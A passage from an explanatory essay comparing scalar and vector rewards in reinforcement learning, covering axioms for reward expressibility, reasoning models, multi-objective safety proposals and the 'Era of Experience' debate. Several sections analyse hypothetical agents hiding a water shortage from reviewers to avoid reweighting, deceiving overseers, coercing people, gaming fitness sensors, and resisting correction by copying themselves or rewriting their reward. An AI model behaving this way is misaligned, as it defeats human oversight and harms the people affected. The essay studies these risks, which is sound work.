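One of these tasks is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. In a smaller example, an agent has two possible actions in each of two states, and the user will accept any policy that chooses different actions in the two states. If both such policies are optimal, then both actions must be optimal in both states, so the policies that repeat an action are optimal as well. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method for checking whether a suitable Markov reward exists for a given task and environment.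 When they tried it on random tasks in small environments, they found some inexpressible tasks under nearly every condition.

Bowling and colleagues work out exactly what a user's preferences must be like for a Markov reward to represent them. They need five axioms, of which the first four come from the classical theory of rational choice:

- **Completeness:** the user can compare any two prospects, even if only to call them equally good.
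- **Transitivity:** preferences don't go round in circles.
- **Independence:** a preference between two prospects survives mixing each of them with the same third prospect.
- **Continuity:** if one prospect is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- **Temporal indifference:** putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a discount factor between 0 and 1, which may depend on the step.

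The first four are enough for a reward that depends on the whole history. The examples above fail at different points.

| Preferences | Axiom they break | Scalar reward that can still work |
|---|---|---|
| Linear utility | None | Weighted sum at each step |
| Balance in each episode (ESR) | Temporal indifference | Change in utility, if the agent tracks its totals |
| Balance on average (SER) | Independence | None, unless many runs count as one episode |
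| Absolute priority for one objective | Continuity | Large weight, if there are finitely many policies |

As in the earlier example, the ESR user's preference between (3, 3) and (0, 4) reverses after a first step worth (4, 0). No discount factor between 0 and 1 can cause such a reversal. The SER user is indifferent between A and B, so independence requires the user to be indifferent between B and an even mixture of A and B. But this user prefers the mixture.

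Completeness is also open to doubt. Bowling and colleagues note that having no preference between justice and mercy is different from considering them equally good. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), scalar reward can only express goals without incomparable or incommensurable values. A vector reward can keep such values separate for longer, but an agent that has to act will still choose between them.

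Skalse and Abate's main theorem comes closest to the argument in the reply. If a user ranks policies by their average returns on several objectives, a Markov reward can reproduce the whole ranking only if the ranking corresponds to a linear weighting of those objectives. They also prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce any of the standard risk-averse utilities of an existing return across all possible histories. Silver and colleagues allow both the environment and the agent to depend on the full history, so their rewards don't have to be Markov and their agents can track totals. Despite an apparent conflict over risk-averse preferences, the theorems therefore count more against common practice than against Silver and colleagues' position. The argument about SER and the coin flip applies to both the common practice and their position.

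SER and ESR are also limited because each applies utility on only one timescale. Mertens and colleagues describe three workers who share tasks involving a toxic substance. The most skilled worker receives a dose of about 17.5 a day from the worst task, below the level of around 25 at which immediate harm rises steeply. But that adds up to 525 over 30 days, well above the monthly level of around 400. Giving the task to someone else for part of the month would expose them to a daily dose of 28 or 56. A good schedule has to account for both immediate and cumulative harm, which neither criterion does by itself.

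### Hunger, pain and dopamine

If vector rewards are useful, animals should show signs of them, and Vamplew and colleagues argue that they do, since animals have separate drives for food, water, social contact and sex. Even salt intake involves several signals, from taste receptors to sensors that monitor the blood. Pain requires an immediate response, while hunger can go unmet for hours or days, and Vamplew and colleagues conclude that one reward signal couldn't combine them.

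This conclusion doesn't follow from the difference in timing alone, because a single reward could include a large immediate penalty for pain and a small penalty for hunger that grows over time. Vamplew and colleagues also point out that the brain values food more highly when an animal is hungry, so any common scale the brain uses to compare goals must weight them differently as the animal's state changes. But a scalar reward can also depend on how hungry the animal is.

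Their point about dopamine is stronger. Dopamine seems to signal a prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected, rather than the reward itself. An expected reward produces no dopamine release. Evidence that dopamine drives learning in many areas of behaviour therefore neither shows nor rules out that the brain adds all its objectives into one reward.

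Another obvious objection is that natural selection produced animals with many drives by favouring a single criterion, reproductive success. Silver and colleagues describe reproductive success as one possible reward signal behind natural intelligence, and suggest that animals then learn from internal rewards that serve it. Vamplew and colleagues reply that evolution and the animal are separate systems, and that an animal needn't represent reproduction as a goal. They accept that an artificial agent with a scalar reward might also develop internal rewards, but only by modifying its own structure. They consider it more practical to design several objectives directly. That may be good engineering advice, but they have largely conceded that a single criterion could be enough in principle.

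### Models trained with scalar rewards

Reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer, provide newer evidence on what scalar rewards can achieve. A well-known example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. For an early version called R1-Zero, engineers took a model already trained to predict text and rewarded it for correct answers and for following a set format. The model began to reason at greater length and recheck its work, although the engineers didn't reward either habit separately. Silver and colleagues would expect this kind of result. For R1 itself, the engineers added a reward for keeping to one language and summed it with the reward for accuracy, so they settled the trade-off between the two by linear weighting.

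But most of these models' knowledge comes from pretraining, where they learn to predict human text rather than to maximise a reward in an environment. Silver and colleagues allow for prior knowledge but stress how hard it is to construct, and pretraining now supplies a great deal of it. They also expected that learning from a fixed body of data would mostly solve problems whose solutions were already in the data, and that agents would need to interact with an environment to go further. Reasoning models fit that expectation fairly well. But neither they nor the much more capable models of 2026 show that reward alone could have produced their command of language, because all of them build on pretraining.

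AlphaZero is a cleaner test of learning from reward alone, but Go is a narrow environment with one clear objective. Maths problems with checkable answers also have essentially one objective, so success on them is weak evidence of how well a scalar reward handles conflicting objectives.

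## Whether vector rewards make AI safer

Vamplew and colleagues, including Källström, also argue that even if maximising a scalar reward did produce general intelligence, the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour would be unacceptable. This argument doesn't depend on what a single number can express.

Vamplew and colleagues begin with an example from Silver and colleagues, who imagine that an agent rewarded for each round pebble it collects might learn about tides, use vehicles, quarry new pebbles, persuade people to help and build a company. Silver and colleagues present this as a strength of simple rewards. Vamplew and colleagues compare the agent to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent with the goal of making paperclips enslaves humanity and consumes all available resources. Neither reward penalises harm to people, so the pebble collector would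 coerce people rather than persuade them whenever coercion was the easier way to get pebbles.

In a less extreme example, software agents store or sell green energy for homeowners. Each agent should keep a home comfortable at low cost. It might earn more reward by bluffing in its bids or manipulating the market, but the homeowner's neighbours wouldn't accept that.

Designers who try to put everything that matters into a single reward number often get it wrong. Vamplew and colleagues point out that specifying a reward is hard even in trivial systems, and that agents find ways to score well without doing what the designer wanted. Saying that a squirrel maximises "survival" doesn't tell an engineer how to build a reward that would make a machine behave like one. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites two studies from 2023 as evidence that current ways of specifying rewards may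 often lead to errors.

People also disagree about what an agent should be rewarded for. Philosophers are divided on basic questions of ethics, and values differ between cultures and political parties. Priorities also change, so a system that runs for many years will outlast some of the preferences behind its design. The engineers of a self-driving car have to weigh travel time and energy use against harm to passengers, other people, animals and property. They are rarely ethicists or lawyers, and they may not be responsible for the car once it is on the road. Like the practical guide, Vamplew and colleagues conclude that people other than the engineers should settle these trade-offs, and they add that those people need an agent that can show them the options.

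### What a list of objectives leaves out

A vector reward could give the pebble collector a second objective, avoiding harm to people. How much this helps depends on the utility function. If one injury counts as much as 1,000 pebbles, the agent will accept an injury whenever it brings in more than 1,000 extra pebbles, and an agent that can run a quarrying company will find many chances to do so. A utility function that rejects every policy above a set level of harm would prevent this, provided the agent estimates harm correctly. But much of the protection comes from measuring harm at all, and a designer who can measure harm can also subtract it from a scalar reward.

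A vector reward, like a scalar one, leaves out any objective that its designers didn't list. Suppose the designers of a delivery robot list only speed and injuries. One route crosses a flower bed and another goes around it, and both score 8 for speed and 0 for injuries. Every utility function gives both routes the same score, because its only inputs are those two numbers. If the route across the flower bed is slightly faster, any utility function that rewards speed will score it higher.

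Some of these gaps may be easier to notice in a list than in a formula. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (artificial general intelligence), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley suggest combining several independently specified rewards to reduce the risk of error. This should help when the designers make different mistakes, but not when they all leave out the same thing. They also report that in their work on avoiding side effects, tuning an agent to behave safely was sometimes much harder and slower with a single objective than with several. That is direct evidence for their claim about specification, but only for some of the problems they tried.

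Källström didn't write the post, which is a companion to the joint paper by three of its authors.

### The review-and-adjust cycle

Vamplew and colleagues don't expect anyone to choose the right objectives and utility function on the first attempt. They propose a review-and-adjust cycle in which people inspect an agent's trade-offs after deployment and change its utility function, policy or objectives.

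The agent first learns a set of policies that covers the utility functions its users might have. Someone then selects a policy, or the agent selects one with the help of user feedback, and the agent carries it out. An overseer reviews the outcome after an incident or at a regular inspection. What happens next depends on what went wrong:

| What the review finds | What changes |
|---|---|
| People dislike the outcome or face a new situation | Select a different policy, without retraining |
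| The agent misjudged the value of its actions, or is very uncertain about it | Train further on the same objectives |
| Something important wasn't among the objectives | Add an objective and change the system |

For example, a dam operator who thinks farmers get too little water can switch to a policy that favours irrigation. If the farmers get less water than the agent predicted, the agent needs more training. If fish are dying downstream and no objective covers fish, the operator has to add one.

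The cycle partly answers the objection about missing objectives, because people can add what they forgot. It works best for mistakes that are visible and reversible. If a reservoir has been emptied, people can't refill it in time for the growing season by reviewing the policy, and they may miss slow damage that nobody measures. The first repair is also quick only if the agent has already learned a suitable policy. Learning many policies takes more training as the number of objectives grows, although a tunable agent can reduce the amount by using one network for all the policies.

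A more serious problem is that a capable agent might have an incentive to prevent the adjustment. Suppose farmers complain and the dam operator from the earlier example swaps the weights. The agent will then have to switch from the policy worth (8, 3) to the one worth (5, 6), which lowers its score under the old weights from 6.5 to 5.3. An agent that plans beyond the review and values the future by its current utility function therefore has an incentive to hide the water shortage. It may have one even if it values each year by the weights in force that year, because the swap lowers its best score from 6.5 to 5.7. A vector reward doesn't remove this incentive, because the agent still maximises the utility of the vector.

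Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superintelligent agent may be motivated to deceive its overseers and very good at it, or may reason in ways too complex for people to follow. They accept that their approach may not make such an agent manageable, but they think some oversight is better than none and expect that having several objectives will make an agent more transparent. They also say the overseer could be another AI, or even the agent itself. That could make frequent reviews practical, but a deceptive agent would be a poor choice to review itself.

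### When to ask and how to explain

Some decisions can't wait for a review. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory. The control system recognises an animal, but it has never had to weigh animal safety against human safety, product damage and production. If it detects that it is uncertain which trade-off people would want, it should ask a responsible person, or shut the factory down safely if it can't reach one. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, there is no time for either. The system has to act at once and report what it did, so that people can decide later whether they would have wanted the same action.

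Separate objectives help here because they show where the uncertainty lies. The system may have good estimates of how much production a shutdown would lose and how likely the parrot is to survive, but not of how people would compare the two. An agent that learned from a fixed sum has no separate estimates to show people. But deferring to people doesn't require a vector reward, because a designer can also make an agent with a scalar reward stop when its estimate of the return is uncertain. Both kinds of agent can fail by being confident and wrong. For example, if the designers had forgotten animals, the system might have treated the parrot as a small obstacle.

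Separate estimates can also help people find out why an agent acted as it did. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a robot that breaks a vase and is asked why it didn't swerve. If the robot has one overall value for each action, it can only report that swerving would have lowered that value by, say, 3.451. With separate objectives, it can report that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%.

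The owner can act on the second answer. If the robot overestimated the danger to the dog, it needs better estimates. If the estimate was right but the owner would have taken the risk, the utility function needs changing. The review-and-adjust cycle treats these two faults differently, so useful reviews depend on explanations of this kind.

However, the explanation covers only the objectives on the list and is only as accurate as the estimates. It doesn't show how a neural network arrived at the 0.5%. Engineers could also get some of the same information by training an agent on a scalar reward and having it predict damage and injuries separately. But an agent trained on a vector reward uses the estimates to choose its actions, so they are more likely to reflect its actual reasons.

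### Letting users choose, and stopping at enough

The 2024 paper on utility-based reinforcement learning, which Källström also co-wrote, applies the idea of choosing a policy after training to tasks with a single reward. Vamplew and colleagues propose that an agent learn policies for many utility functions, and that the user choose a policy after seeing what each one does.

Their example is a mining company that can carry on as usual or gamble on exploratory digging. It has contracts to deliver a certain amount, and breaking them would bring a penalty and damage its reputation. The reward is simply the quantity mined. The utility function is:

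u = d × (quantity mined) − c × (p + h)

Here *d* is the price per unit, *c* is 1 if the company breaks its contracts and 0 otherwise, *p* is the penalty and *h* is the cost of the damaged reputation. Nobody knows *h*, so the agent learns a policy for each of many possible values.

Suppose the price is 1, the contracts require 50 units and the penalty is 10. Normal work always produces 60 units, for a utility of 60. Exploration produces 30 or 120 units with equal probability, for an average utility of 75 − ½(10 + *h*), or 70 − ½*h*. Exploration is therefore better only if *h* is below 20. The managers now only have to judge whether their reputation is worth more than 20, rather than put an exact figure on it.

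Vamplew and colleagues propose treating attitudes to risk and the discount factor in the same way. Engineers usually fix the discount factor before training without showing users its effects. Their approach gives users more control than a finished agent would, but engineers still decide what to measure and which family of utility functions to offer. The user also may not speak for everyone affected. In the mining example, managers choose how much risk to take with their customers' deliveries, and the customers have no say.

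The same paper discusses satisficing, which means aiming for a good enough result instead of the best possible one. With several objectives, an agent can turn its attention to another objective once it has enough of the first. With only one, making extra reward less valuable doesn't stop the agent from wanting more. Vamplew and colleagues therefore suggest a utility function that falls once the return passes a target:

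u = −|target − return|

With a target of 100 pebbles, collecting 100 gives a utility of 0, collecting 90 gives −10 and collecting 1,000 gives −900, so the agent has no reason to collect more than 100. Vamplew and colleagues accept that designers could build the target into an ordinary reward, but keeping it in the utility function lets one agent learn policies for many targets, so that people can compare the policies.

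The formula is safer under ESR than under SER. A gamble that yields 0 or 200 pebbles with equal probability averages 100, so it gets a perfect score of 0 under SER, although every outcome misses the target by 100. Under ESR it scores −100.

Under ESR, the agent still maximises expected utility. Suppose a modest plan has a 99% chance of ending with exactly 100 pebbles and otherwise ends with none. Its expected utility is −1. If fencing off the beach to keep everyone away raises the chance to 99.9%, expected utility rises to −0.1, so the agent prefers the fence. The target removes the incentive to collect endless pebbles, but not the incentive to secure the first 100 at other people's expense. Preventing that would require another objective or a limit on what the agent may do. The 2024 paper is a short proposal without experiments, so it provides no evidence of how such agents behave in practice.

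### The forum debate

In their LessWrong post, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley argue for vector rewards to readers who already worry about AI safety. They describe an agent with a primary objective, such as collecting rocks, and further objectives for safety, law, social norms and ethics. These objectives can conflict, for instance when keeping someone safe requires breaking the law. They also recall that after a talk they gave in 2015, Richard Sutton, who co-wrote "Reward is enough", told them "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

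One commenter agreed that people need to get a lot of information about human values into an AI, but didn't see why learning from several rewards was an especially interesting way to do it. The commenter asked for an example that wasn't an obvious consequence of splitting the reward into several channels. Vamplew replied that he wasn't claiming reinforcement learning was the best or only route to general intelligence. But influential researchers at DeepMind were promoting it and had the resources to try it, so he thought it essential that they use several objectives. He said a scalar reward is harder to specify, makes the best trade-off harder to learn and leaves the agent unable to adapt when values change.

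This is a good reason to prefer a vector if someone is going to build such an agent anyway. It doesn't really answer the commenter, because all three advantages come from splitting the reward, which gives the designers no new information about human values. Vamplew also suggested treating several ethical frameworks as separate objectives and having the agent look for the best compromise when they disagree. But the best compromise depends on the utility function, as it did for policies A, B and C earlier, and someone still has to make the ethical decision of which function to use.

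Another commenter supported the multi-objective approach but wanted to go further and build useful agents that don't depend purely on maximising reward. They also mocked "Reward is enough" as so reductionist that its arguments would equally support a "physics-is-enough" hypothesis, and criticised it for giving so little attention to what real reward signals look like.

### Rewards that adapt to feedback

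Two of those authors, Silver and Sutton, later took up the subject in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), where they predict that AI agents will learn mostly from their own experience rather than from human data. They concede that pursuing a single signal doesn't seem to give people a general-purpose AI they can steer reliably. They propose a reward that adapts to the user. A neural network turns information about the agent's interactions with the user and the environment into a scalar reward. The network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish.

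The user's satisfaction then helps to correct the network. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback as the overall goal and signals from the environment as the means. They apply it to the paperclip maximiser, arguing that if people show concern, the system can change the reward before paperclips use up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that agents which act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

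This is fairly close to the review-and-adjust cycle. Both start from many measurements and expect people to correct mistakes after seeing the results. The main difference is when the measurements are combined into one number. In Silver and Sutton's design this happens before the agent receives its reward, so the agent may have to learn again when the reward changes. In the 2022 proposal, the agent sees every objective and can prepare policies in advance. People can also inspect the trade-offs it makes, whereas they may be hard to see in a neural network that produces a reward. But Silver and Sutton's users don't have to state a utility function or choose from a long list of policies.

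Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the plan will fail. An agent with a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps could force its user to exercise, drug them to make them sleep, or attach the step counter to a paint shaker. A vector with separate entries for the three measurements would be just as easy to cheat.

Engineers today train an agent, watch it, switch it off if it misbehaves and change the reward. Byrnes expects this to work for a while. But he expects an agent that plans well enough to treat correction as an obstacle, and it may behave well until nobody can stop it. He adds that such an agent would judge its plans by learned estimates of value, which can be wrong in new situations. A bad outcome normally corrects these estimates, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already copied itself to another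 computer or rewritten its own reward.

These objections apply equally to the review-and-adjust cycle, which also relies on learned estimates and correction after the fact. Byrnes's prediction is about future agents that learn mainly from reward, and he supports it with reasoning and analogies to human behaviour rather than a test of such an agent. He doesn't extend his argument fully to today's language models, which get most of their behaviour from human text, and he counts their apparent kindness as some evidence that they are not secretly indifferent to people.

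### Several rewards in language models

Language models already learn from several rewards at once, often through linear weighting. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) describes one such reward for following instructions in Indic languages:

reward = (task score) + 0.3 × (language score) − 0.3 × (repetition score)

The task score is the share of instructions that an answer satisfies, and the language score is the share of its words in the right script. Suppose two answers contain no repetition, and one satisfies all ten instructions in the wrong script while the other satisfies seven in the right script. Both get a total score of 1. Training compares each total with the average of other answers to the same prompt, so it encourages both equally. A vector reward would distinguish (1, 0) from (0.7, 1), but someone would still have to decide which is better. Separate scores can also fail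 to serve their purpose, since an answer in the right script can still be wrong.

The trade-off matters more when one of the scores is for safety. *PoEM* (2026), a paper on predicting the results of reinforcement learning from existing policies, takes separate scores for helpfulness and safety from a single reward model, a neural network that rates answers. It combines the scores using three pairs of weights: 0.5 and 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, and 0.25 and 0.75. Suppose a detailed but risky answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while a cautious one scores 0.4 and 0.8.

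| Weight on helpfulness / safety | Risky answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.725 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.7 |

The cautious answer wins under two of the three pairs of weights. But even with the largest weight on safety, three extra points of helpfulness make up for one lost point of safety. A utility function with a minimum level of safety would rule out that exchange, the kind of protection Vamplew and colleagues want.

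Neither of these reward designs tests whether keeping the scores separate makes a model safer. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same data and scores, adding up the scores for one copy and keeping them separate for the other. They could then compare how often each copy gives harmful answers at the same level of helpfulness. The utility function would have to be non-linear or change after training, because with fixed linear weights both copies would have the same goal, and any difference would show only which copy had learned it better.
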